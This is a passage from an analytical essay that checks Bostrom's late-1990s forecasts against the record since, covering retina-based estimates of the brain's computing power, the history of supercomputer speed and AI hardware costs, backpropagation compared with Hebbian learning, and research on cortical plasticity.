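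Hughes was worried about extra complexity, which would raise the number of operations. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose had made a more radical suggestion, that microtubules sustain coherent quantum states that the brain uses for high-level thought. If so, an ordinary computer might need far more operations to imitate the brain, or might be the wrong kind of machine. Bostrom thought the idea implausible, and his paper assumes that quantum effects don't matter for modelling high-level brain functions. All his hardware dates depend on that assumption, which neuroscientists have not challenged much since. Carlsmith left microtubules out of his 2020 list of the brain's possible signalling mechanisms, partly for lack of time and partly because he had the impression that they get little attention in the field.

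### Is the cortex at least as redundant as the retina?

Bostrom argued that savings in the retina would carry over to the cortex because the cortex should be, if anything, the more redundant of the two. Finding edges is a low-level task, so evolution and learning have presumably optimised it more thoroughly than abstract thought. If so, a program could replace a large group of cortical neurons with even less computing than it would need to replace a similar group in the retina.

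Some evidence suggests redundancy in the cortex. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, a retina specialist at Caltech, says the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one noisy neuron cannot do it reliably. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Wärnberg and Kumar, who suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. That may overstate the redundancy, since activity during an experiment may not show everything a network can do.

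Meister also says the retina is not particularly simple. It probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. This supports Bostrom in one respect. If a program can imitate the retina with little computation, it is not because the retina is unusually crude tissue.

But two equally redundant circuits can differ in how much computing each neuron needs. Cortical neurons can have tens of thousands of inputs, more than neurons in the retina. Signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, while the cortex has a lot of feedback between regions. Baccus thinks this feedback might make timing important down to a millisecond, whereas his retina models average over 10 milliseconds. The retina adapts to light levels but seems to learn much less than the rest of the brain, and researchers who looked for stored images in it found none. Bostrom may well be right about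 redundancy, but these differences could cancel the savings he expected from it.

Bostrom's synapse formula gives 5 × 10^11 for the retina, based on a billion synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This is 500 times Moravec's figure. Sarpeshkar's estimate assumes at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, and comes to about 10^10, only ten times Moravec's figure. Much of the apparent redundancy in the retina therefore comes from the high signalling rate and the 5 bits that Bostrom assumed, as it does in the brain as a whole.

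### Evidence from the ear

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that a similar calculation for hearing agreed with Moravec's. Researchers had reproduced the early stages of auditory processing, and scaling up from these again gave about 10^14 for the whole brain. He did not name the source or explain how the calculation scaled from the auditory system to the whole brain.

Evidence from two senses is better than evidence from one, but both may be atypical of the brain. Meister explains that scientists understand the edges of the nervous system best because they control the input to a sensory organ and know what its output is for. In the middle of the brain, they can record a neuron's spikes without knowing which features of them matter. Moravec's method needs a circuit whose job is already clear, and such circuits are mostly found at the edges, so estimates based on the ear and the retina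 could be wrong in the same way.

### What newer models of the retina cost

Moravec had told Hughes that his estimate would hold unless the retina did something nobody suspected. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion, though Carlsmith was not sure how much of this biologists already knew at the time. It can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when an expected flash does not appear. It also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

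Newer models try to predict exactly when ganglion cells fire, whatever information the cells carry. Baccus and his colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from salamander retinas shown natural scenes. A cell's responses vary a little even when the same scene is repeated, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The correlation between the network's predictions and a cell's responses was about 85–90% as high as the correlation between the cell's own responses to repeated showings.

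The network takes in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. For every new step, the first of its three layers performs about 187 million operations, the second about 10 million and the last about 11,000. Predicting one cell therefore takes nearly 20 billion operations a second. Predicting another cell from the same patch changes only the last layer and adds about a million operations a second.

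The estimate for the whole retina therefore depends heavily on how many cells can share a network. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. Baccus thought it was easy to imagine that many cells sharing a network, but a typical experiment involves 5 to 15. With ten cells per network, the retina would need about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

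Carlsmith also used a 2017 model of primate retinal cells by Eleanor Batty and colleagues. He estimated that it needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the retina if every cell needs its own copy. Scaling these two retina estimates by factors of 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The top of that range is a million times Moravec's estimate for the brain.

These figures may still be incomplete. Baccus's group had hardly tested the model in dim light or with sudden changes in brightness, and had not yet checked whether it reproduced the way cells fire together. A model can also score well despite an important failure. Baccus remarks that a model that misses a tiger in the bushes might lose only a tiny fraction of its correlation with the real retina.

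The case that the figures are too high is stronger. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that running EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, on ten images a second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. It sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into a thousand categories. Baccus's network needs twice as much computing to predict how cells respond to a small black-and-white patch. Recognising an object must involve some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and much that the retina never does. The extra computing therefore seems to come from the design of Baccus's network and the requirement that it match each cell's firing.

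Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second for each ganglion cell, and the newer models use 10,000 to 100,000 times more. Carlsmith found it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted could account for so large a gap, especially because the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. Baccus thought a fairly small network would probably be enough to reproduce the retina, and that building in some of the retina's biological mechanisms could make his models simpler. Carlsmith treats the neural-network estimates as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

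### Can 10^14 serve as a minimum?

Bostrom wrote that the minimum computing power for human-level intelligence would "probably not be less than about 10^14 ops", even though he thought very advanced optimisation might reduce the requirement. Moravec's calculation cannot support that lower limit, because he worked out what an existing kind of program needs to do the retina's job, and a better program might need less. Meister would scale up from the retina to get an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain, and he expects human-level AI to need less computing because it will use methods better suited to silicon. The Foresight Institute's post also calls Moravec's figure "a reasonable upper bound".

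Bostrom's estimate of 10^14 also fails as a minimum under his own approach. Scaling by neurons, as he said he was doing, gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by volume with Sarpeshkar's measurements gives 4 × 10^12. The neural-network estimates don't make 10^14 a minimum either, because a machine can be intelligent without reproducing the firing of every cell in an eye. The figure holds up better as a rough middle estimate, since it is within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's 10^15.

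Bostrom's earliest hardware date, 2004, comes from this figure. At the same growth rates, supercomputers would have been powerful enough between about 2000 and 2002 if the figure were 10^13, and by 1997 if it were 10^12. Hardware might therefore have been sufficient for years before 2004 without anyone knowing how to program it.

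## Did computers become fast enough when he said they would?

Supercomputers reached both of Bostrom's estimates of the brain's processing power when he predicted they would. The fastest machine reached 10^14 operations per second in 2005, within his range of 2004 to 2008, and 10^17 in 2018, within his range of 2015 to 2024. He was too cautious about AI laboratories, which he thought might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same speed.

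### The calculation behind the dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 required a 67-fold increase, or 6.1 doublings, which would take until the beginning of 2004 if speed doubled every 12 months and until early 2007 if it doubled every 18 months. Bostrom gives 2008 for the slower case without explaining the extra year. He may have rounded up to seven doublings, which would take until the middle of 2008.

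Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, which gives the end of 2013 or the beginning of 2022. Bostrom's dates, 2015 and 2024, fit the figure he had before rounding, 2.5 × 10^17, which takes 17.4 doublings. He seems to have rounded the brain estimate in his text but not in his calculation, so the dates when computers passed each number are both worth checking.

Bostrom started from ASCI Red, an Intel computer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. TOP500's *ASCI Red*, an entry in a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, gives two speeds for November 1997. The machine's theoretical peak was 1.83 × 10^12, and it reached 1.34 × 10^12 on Linpack, a test that times a computer solving a huge set of equations. Bostrom's figure is closest to the peak of 1.45 × 10^12 that TOP500 gives for June of that year. Starting from the measured speed in November would delay his dates by only two or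 three months.

Bostrom left out one faster option, distributed computing over the internet. Organisers of a volunteer project hoped to get 10^13 operations per second from a hundred thousand home computers running a screen saver. Bostrom thought brain simulations might also run well this way, but he treated this only as another reason to expect computing power to keep growing.

### The record since 1997

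The table compares the Linpack speeds of the fastest machines on the list with the speeds projected by Bostrom's two growth rates, starting from 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997.

| List | Fastest machine | Measured speed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | ASCI White | 4.9 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^12 |
| June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
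| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 4.2 × 10^17 | 8.9 × 10^18 | 4.9 × 10^16 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 7.6 × 10^20 | 9.5 × 10^17 |

IBM's BlueGene/L reached 7.072 × 10^13 operations per second in November 2004, just short of Moravec's 10^14, according to Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005). IBM and the US Department of Energy then doubled its size, and it became the first machine above 10^14 on a TOP500 list (*June 2005*, 2005). IBM's Summit was the first above 10^17, at 1.22 × 10^17 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2018). Two years later, Japan's Fugaku passed Bostrom's unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, at 4.16 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2020). LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 and still holds it in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

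The top speed doubled about every 15 months from ASCI Red to Fugaku, midway between Bostrom's two rates. Since then it has doubled only every 30 months, as LineShine is 5.3 times as fast as Fugaku was six years earlier. The average doubling time from 1997 to 2026 is therefore about 17 months. The top speed is still a little over twice Bostrom's slower projection, down from more than eight times in 2020.

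Part of the slowdown may come from the list itself, which includes only machines whose speed someone reports. LineShine, for example, did not appear on the list until it entered at number one. The November 2026 list has 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Companies have built far larger installations for AI, but most of them never appear on the list.

Bostrom checked the early part of this record in his postscripts, and the first two were somewhat too optimistic. In October 1998 he reported that IBM would deliver a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second in 2000, for $85 million, and he thought this was on schedule or slightly ahead. The machine, ASCI White, had the promised peak speed, at 1.23 × 10^13, but reached only 4.9 × 10^12 on the Linpack benchmark (TOP500, 2000), which was below even the 18-month projection. The same 8,192 processors had reached 7.2 × 10^12 by the next list (TOP500,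 2001).

In August 2000 Bostrom wrote that hardware was moving "somewhat faster than expected", because IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene that would exceed 10^15 operations per second in about 2005. The Blue Gene of 2005 was much slower. InternetNews' *IBM’s Blue Gene Tops Supercomputer List* gives a planned peak of 3.6 × 10^14 operations per second for the finished machine, almost exactly the speed that doubling every 12 months would have produced by then.

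Bostrom was right in his third postscript, from October 2005, that computers had passed Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. He gave BlueGene/L's speed as 2.6 × 10^14, and the next month TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) listed it at 2.8 × 10^14. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described the machine as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which matches its speed divided by Moravec's figure. The comparison made headlines, although nobody had a program that could make BlueGene/L think.

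### How growth continued

Bostrom didn't trust Moore's law as a guide beyond about 2012. For later dates, he thought forecasters would have to study what is physically possible, but such studies don't show when anyone will build it. He also expected silicon chips to reach a physical limit in about 2007. That worried him less, because computing power had kept growing through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Engineers were working on several ways to continue that growth, including extreme ultraviolet light to draw finer circuits, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and chips with more layers.

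Moravec had a historical reason for the same confidence. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles warning that progress would soon end. Instead, it sped up. Research laboratories already had the solutions, but the engineers perfecting existing methods had barely noticed them.

Chipmakers still use silicon in 2026, and they do now draw their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. But individual processors stopped getting much faster, and most of the growth came from using more of them at once. Comparing ASCI Red with LineShine shows how much. At peak, LineShine is about 1.5 million times as fast as ASCI Red was in November 1997. The increase has three parts:

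- The processor clock, which sets the pace of each basic step, went from 200 million ticks a second to 1.55 billion, or 7.75 times as many.
- The number of cores, the units that carry out instructions, went from 9,152 to 13.8 million, or about 1,500 times as many.
- Each core went from one operation per tick to 128.

If clock speed alone had improved, the fastest computer today would run at about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second, well short of Moravec's figure.

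Bostrom wrote in 1997 that brain-like computation could be spread over many moderately fast processors, and in 2000 that Blue Gene would get its power from parallelism. The 2005 Blue Gene had 65,536 cores running at a modest 700 MHz, according to TOP500.

More processors help only if the program divides well among them. Moravec had learned this in 1992, when he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 tiny processors. He arranged the work in half a dozen ways, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation. Neural networks divide much better, since most of their work is multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time.

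Graphics chips suit this kind of work. Manufacturers designed them to calculate many points of an image at the same time, so they have thousands of simple arithmetic units where an ordinary processor has a few complicated ones. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) lists six graphics chips in each of Summit's 4,356 nodes, or about 26,000 in all. By June 2026, 277 of the 500 machines in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) used graphics chips or similar accelerators. However, a machine can be fast without them, as LineShine is, according to TOP500 (2026).

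Budgets grew too. Bostrom had cited a planned $94 million machine, capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, as evidence that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. Over the long term, the extra funding came. Data Center Dynamics reported that Fugaku cost $1 billion over six years of development. The machines also got bigger, judging by their electricity use. BlueGene/L drew 0.7 megawatts in June 2005, and LineShine draws 42, about 59 times as much. The record therefore overstates what Moore's law achieved, because Bostrom used the term for growth in the computing power that a fixed sum buys.

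### Why the kind of operation matters

Price comparisons depend on what counts as an operation. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Scientists want that accuracy because small errors can build up over billions of steps in a simulation of the weather or a nuclear explosion. A 32-bit number is accurate to about 7 digits, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), and newer graphics chips also offer faster, less precise formats. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits or even 8.

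Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less work. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two 2-digit numbers takes only four. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are similarly smaller, so a chip designer can fit many low-precision multipliers into the space of one 64-bit multiplier.

How much faster a computer runs in low precision varies by machine, so which computer is the fastest in the world depends on the precision required. TOP500 also publishes results for a test in which computers do most of the work in low precision and then correct the answer to full accuracy. El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the main list, is 9.6 times as fast on this test as on Linpack. LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast and drops to fourth place. A machine that the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's AI chips is 24.4 times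 as fast.

Low-precision tests are better for comparing computers with a brain, because the synapse counts allow only a few bits per signal. By June 2020, Fugaku and Summit had reached 1.45 × 10^18 and 5.5 × 10^17 operations per second, respectively, on an early version of the low-precision test, so Summit too had passed Bostrom's unrounded figure. Computers therefore reached the speed he specified a little earlier than the Linpack record suggests.

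Supercomputers are much slower on another test, HPCG, in which the computer does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory and so spends most of its time moving data. LineShine leads this ranking too, but at 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. No supercomputer has reached 10^17 on HPCG yet. A simulation that followed every synapse might behave more like HPCG than like Linpack, because the computer would have to look up the synapse that each signal reached but would then do very little arithmetic.

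### What $100 million buys

In his August 2000 postscript, Bostrom proposed measuring the hardware available for superintelligence by how much computing power an inflation-adjusted sum, such as $100 million, can buy, rather than by the speed of the fastest computer.

The starting point is ASCI White, which cost $85 million. At that rate, $100 million would have bought a peak of about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second in 2000. That $100 million is worth roughly $190 million today.

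Colossus, a computer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, shows how much AI computing power $190 million buys. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Rahman and colleagues put its hardware cost at $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 for each chip with its share of the other equipment. Each chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At that price, $190 million buys about 5,400 chips with a combined speed of 5.4 × 10^18 operations per second, more than 50 times Bostrom's upper figure for the brain.

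Newer chips deliver even more speed per dollar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, AI chips delivered about 1.4 × 10^12 "bit-operations" per second for each dollar. If the unit counts one 16-bit operation as 16 bit-operations, as it appears to, $190 million buys chips with a combined speed of about 1.7 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, not including the servers and networks needed to run them. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted launch price of the 2016 P100, but its speed advantage is larger than that.

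The result is less impressive in 64-bit arithmetic. At Fugaku's price for computing speed, Bostrom's $100 million, equivalent to about $150 million in 2020, would have bought about 6 × 10^16 operations per second. That is a little below his upper figure, although Fugaku's price includes the cost of developing a new processor. By this stricter measure, Fugaku reached his upper figure on time only because its owners spent several times his budget.

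Between ASCI White and Colossus, the computing power a fixed sum could buy doubled about every 16 months. Part of that growth came from the change from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. If each 64-bit operation is counted as four 16-bit ones, the doubling time is about 18 months, which matches the slower of Bostrom's two rates.

Recent progress has been slower. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Computing power per dollar therefore rose by only about 30% a year, doubling every two and a half years. For the chips alone, Epoch AI (2026) estimates a rise of 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 21 months, with an uncertainty range that includes 18 months but not 12. AI companies got ahead of Bostrom's projection by spending more. On a fixed budget, their computing power would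 have grown more slowly than he assumed.

### When AI laboratories got the machines

Bostrom allowed AI laboratories ten years, so they had until 2015 to reach 10^14 operations per second, counting from 2005, and until 2028 to reach 10^17, counting from 2018.

Computers met the first deadline easily. A good graphics chip of 2015 performed about 6 × 10^12 32-bit operations per second, so a laboratory needed only 17 of them to reach 10^14. By 2018 a single V100, the graphics chip in Summit, could perform about 10^14 operations per second at low precision.

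Computers also met the second deadline years early. In August 2024, Google's data centre in Papillion had the computing capacity of 80,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 8 × 10^19 low-precision operations per second, or 800 times Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17. Laboratories probably reached that figure well before 2024, since a thousand V100 chips would have been enough.

AI researchers used to wait for machines like those at the weapons laboratories, but now they have bigger ones. Companies paid for most of this, not the funding agencies Bostrom had in mind. In Pilz and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI notes that many of the early leading clusters, such as Summit, belonged to governments or universities, but that private clusters have since grown much faster.

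### Who would pay for it

Unlike Bostrom, Moravec had thought supercomputers were too valuable to use for AI. In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the reasoning behind Moravec's forecast. If progress in AI depends on computing power, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers?

Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer that costs the same. If the price of computing halves every year, their computers reach human level in year 20. If there are instead only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, their machines reach human level in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much per researcher therefore gains only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

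In April, another commentator, David Villa, argued that $20 million would be well spent simply to prove that human-level AI was possible, since physicists spent far more on testing their theories. He added that if $20 million would get close to human level, $30 or $40 million might go beyond it. He thought the resulting machine could help design better and cheaper ones, so the first investment would pay for everything that followed.

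Moravec answered that the project would need at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because somebody has to keep an expensive computer running and supplied with work. He saw too little "perceived need or plausibility that it would pay off". He wrote that physicists had been in the same position before the Second World War, and that governments noticed them only because of the atomic bomb. He preferred to work patiently towards AI in about 2020 rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

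Villa was closer to what happened, although he too was thinking of sums that are tiny by today's standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site at New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. That is nearly 25 times what LineShine draws. Epoch AI (2025) gives a typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other equipment, so a site of this size costs roughly $36 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 900 times the price of the supercomputer Moravec thought too valuable to use for AI.

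The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit operations per second. That is enough for 15,000 brains by Bostrom's higher estimate of the brain's computing power, or 15 million by his lower one. This is a peak speed, and several companies share the site, so no single program is likely to get all of it. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, much faster than either of Bostrom's growth rates.

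Moravec foresaw some of this. He told Hanson that "Maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers much more computing power, and Microsoft now owns the seventh-fastest machine on the TOP500 list and a much larger data centre in Atlanta that OpenAI uses. He also told Villa that market forces could generate investment "dwarfing any government program". He expected the market to be for household and industrial robots, but the companies paying for such computers mostly sell software.

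Moravec's date for a brain-scale computer costing $1,000, the 2020s, has also held up. By Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips performs about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, just short of his 10^14, or twice as many with 8 bits. Data-centre chips aren't sold in $1,000 portions, and the comparison also overstates their speed, because Moravec rated computers by how well they ran a range of ordinary programs, while an AI chip reaches its full speed only on a few kinds of calculation. Sandberg had warned him in 1998 that MIPS were a poor way to compare machines of very different design. Even so, Moravec's price forecast was about right, though he was wrong to think that AI research would have to wait for brain-scale computers to become that cheap.

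## Did brain research supply the software by 2012?

Recent brain research contributed little to the 2012 breakthrough in machine learning. The program behind it learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had expected to work badly in large networks, and neuroscientists still don't know which learning rules the brain uses. Bostrom was right to bet on machines that learn, but he was wrong to expect the learning method to come from neuroscience.

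### The plan and the fifteen years

Bostrom wanted to avoid building a mind by hand. His example of that approach was Cyc, a huge collection of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering for more than a decade. He conceded in his 1997 draft that if this were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to think strong AI would never happen.

Bostrom instead proposed a childlike network, which would need learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already provide the input. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that "we are not very far from knowing what these rules are". The starting structure worried him more, because a baby's brain has an inborn layout and neuroscientists did not know how much of it a machine would have to copy.

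The guess of fifteen years, or about 2012, covered both the rules and the structure. It was for understanding the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer, not for understanding the brain fully. In support, Bostrom pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982. He also listed tools that would speed it up, such as electrodes that record many cells at once, better scanners, and drugs that act on a single type of receptor. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't show how much remained to be discovered. The 1998 review *Cortical Plasticity* says there was no general theory of how the cortex operates.

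In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) repeated the plan without the 2012 date and suggested that hardware, software and sensory equipment might all be ready within fifty years. He added a second route that does not require understanding how thinking works. Tiny machines would take a frozen brain apart and record every neuron and synapse, and a computer would simulate the brain from that record.

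### Two ways to change a connection

A very small network is enough to show how the two learning rules in Bostrom's paper differ. It has one input, two middle units called A and B, and one output. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. (Real networks also apply a simple curve to each sum, which this example leaves out.)

Suppose the input is 1 and its connections to A and B both have a weight of 0.5, so A and B each pass on 0.5. A's connection to the output has a weight of 0.8, and B's has −0.4. The output is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the trainer wants it to be 1.

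The output is 0.8 too low, and backpropagation starts from this error. To find how A should change, the program multiplies the error by the weight of A's connection to the output, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For B it gets 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. A should therefore send a stronger signal and B a weaker one, because B's signal pushes the output down. The program then changes each weight by the product of three numbers: the error at the connection's receiving end, the signal that came through it, and a small step size, here 0.1.

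Hebbian learning has no target and no error. The program multiplies the activity at the two ends of a connection and strengthens the connection in proportion. With the same step size, the two rules give these results:

| | Start | After one backpropagation step | After one Hebbian step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from input to A | 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.55 |
| Weight from input to B | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.55 |
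| Weight from A to output | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Weight from B to output | −0.4 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Output | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.231 |

Both outputs went up, but the Hebbian output would have gone up even if the target had been 0. Hebbian learning can find patterns in unlabelled data, such as inputs that tend to occur together, but it can't by itself steer a network towards a goal. Unless something restrains it, the most active connections also keep growing stronger.

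### Why backpropagation seemed a dead end

Bostrom thought backpropagation was unlike the brain, and he saw two other problems with it. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed somebody to supply the right answer for every output neuron, and except for a few well-defined tasks, he could not see who would do that in everyday life.

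In the draft, Bostrom had called Hebbian learning "perfectly scaleable" by contrast. Each update involves only the two units a connection joins, however large the network is, so the work grows in proportion to the number of connections. The same is true of backpropagation. In the example above, the program sent the error back with one multiplication per connection, so a network with twice as many connections would need about twice as many multiplications.

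A learning rule that takes little computation per update can still teach a large network little, because the network may need many updates and they may not improve its performance. In networks with many layers, the error signal tended to fade on its way back. The curve that researchers commonly used in the 1990s shrank the signal at least fourfold at every layer, unless large weights made up for it. Without such weights, at most about a millionth of the signal was left after ten layers, so the weights nearest the input barely changed. Hebbian learning avoids this problem because it sends no error back, but for the same reason the early layers may never learn what the task requires.

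By October 1998 Bostrom was more careful. He now said only that Hebbian learning "might" scale better, and he thought it would at least need help from learning by reward, and maybe from other rules yet to be discovered. He also admitted that nobody had explained how Hebbian learning could store structured knowledge in long-term memory, a problem he had written about in 1996.

### Evidence that the cortex is a general learner

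The plan would fail if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, because programmers would need far more than fifteen years to copy them all. Bostrom argued that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device and specialises mostly through experience. He noted that young children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over. He made an exception for older parts of the brain such as the hippocampus, without which people cannot learn new facts.

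His best-known evidence comes from ferrets. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported operations on newborn ferrets that redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the relay station for hearing, which feeds the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to visual features. Two later experiments strengthened the result. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reported that the cells formed clusters that preferred lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. The other experiment, described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), tested behaviour. Ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still detect lights on the rewired side after researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway there, but not after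 researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

In 1991, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. The touch area normally contains "barrels", clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex normally has no barrels, but the transplants grew them in roughly the normal pattern. Bostrom cited this as proof that visual cortex can take over the functions of touch cortex. That slightly overstates the result, because the experiment showed that the right anatomy had formed but did not test whether the rats could feel with it.

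The third study, *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (Cohen, Corwell, Hallett and colleagues, 1997), used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt parts of the cortex while people identified letters by touch. In people blind from an early age, pulses over the visual cortex caused errors with both Braille and raised Roman letters, and distorted what they felt. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people. In a later study, *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), single pulses over the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel a touch on their fingers, whereas sighted people saw only flashes.

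Bostrom relied on Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski for the theory behind these findings. In *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997), they argue that the brain's circuits grow in response to the activity that the environment causes in them, which leaves less for the genes to specify. The journal printed criticism alongside it, including the commentary *Radical empiricism is not constructive* (1997), which objects that such a brain "could not act" and calls the computational arguments misleading and often wrong.

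Bostrom also drew on anatomy. The cortex has much the same layers, cell types and wiring throughout, and even across species, as one would expect if it applied one general method to many problems. Dolphins and whales complicate this argument because they have larger cortices than people but no language. Bostrom described an experiment in which a dolphin learned to release fish into both halves of a divided pool but apparently failed to tell its neighbour how. He suggested that the missing ingredient might be something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

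Bostrom's last argument was that human intelligence diverged from that of other apes too quickly, by evolutionary standards, for evolution to have built much detailed knowledge into the new parts of the cortex. This limits how much innate knowledge separates humans from other apes, but an AI developer must also supply whatever evolution had already built into the brains of earlier mammals over a much longer time.

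### The case for inborn structure

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual reading of nearly all this evidence. They say an area of cortex has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation, and supports new behaviour as a result. In their view, no known case meets all three conditions, even in early development.

The ferrets come closest. They had a new input and a new map of line angles, but in the behavioural test they only had to notice a light and tell it from a sound. Auditory cortex already detects signals, so this may not have required a new ability. Surgeons also did the rewiring, which would not have happened naturally.

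Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of the Braille result because the pulses caused more errors over the visual cortex than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand. Magnetic pulses can affect more distant regions, and a later study found that pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors might have had more to do with language than with touch. That explanation fits poorly with the reports of distorted sensations and of people feeling a touch on their fingers when nobody had touched them, though the pulses' effects on other regions could perhaps account for both.

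Their explanation is that injury or blindness strengthens connections that were already present. For example, an area of visual cortex that responds to written words also becomes active when sighted people learn to read Braille by touch. Babies who have a stroke in the left hemisphere sometimes develop normal language using the matching areas on the right, but those areas help with language in healthy people too. Children born with dense cataracts could make out some things immediately after the cataracts were removed, even at age 12, and they even fell for visual illusions. If other senses had taken over their visual cortex, removing the cataracts so late should have achieved little.

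Experiments on deaf cats suggest that an area of cortex can keep its function while switching to a different sense. In three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers cooled an area that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off. The cats could then hardly locate lights on the opposite side, but the same cooling did not affect vision in hearing cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. Cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate the lights, so the auditory areas were not enough on their own to locate them.

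Other researchers think the cortex is more flexible than this. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, use evidence from people born blind to argue that young cortex can take on a wide range of functions. Some of the evidence is hard to explain by the strengthening of existing connections, because it involves grammar and arithmetic, which are very different from vision. According to Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to spoken sentences when the grammar is more complex, and people with stronger responses do better on grammar tasks. Their visual cortex also responds to the difficulty of mental arithmetic.

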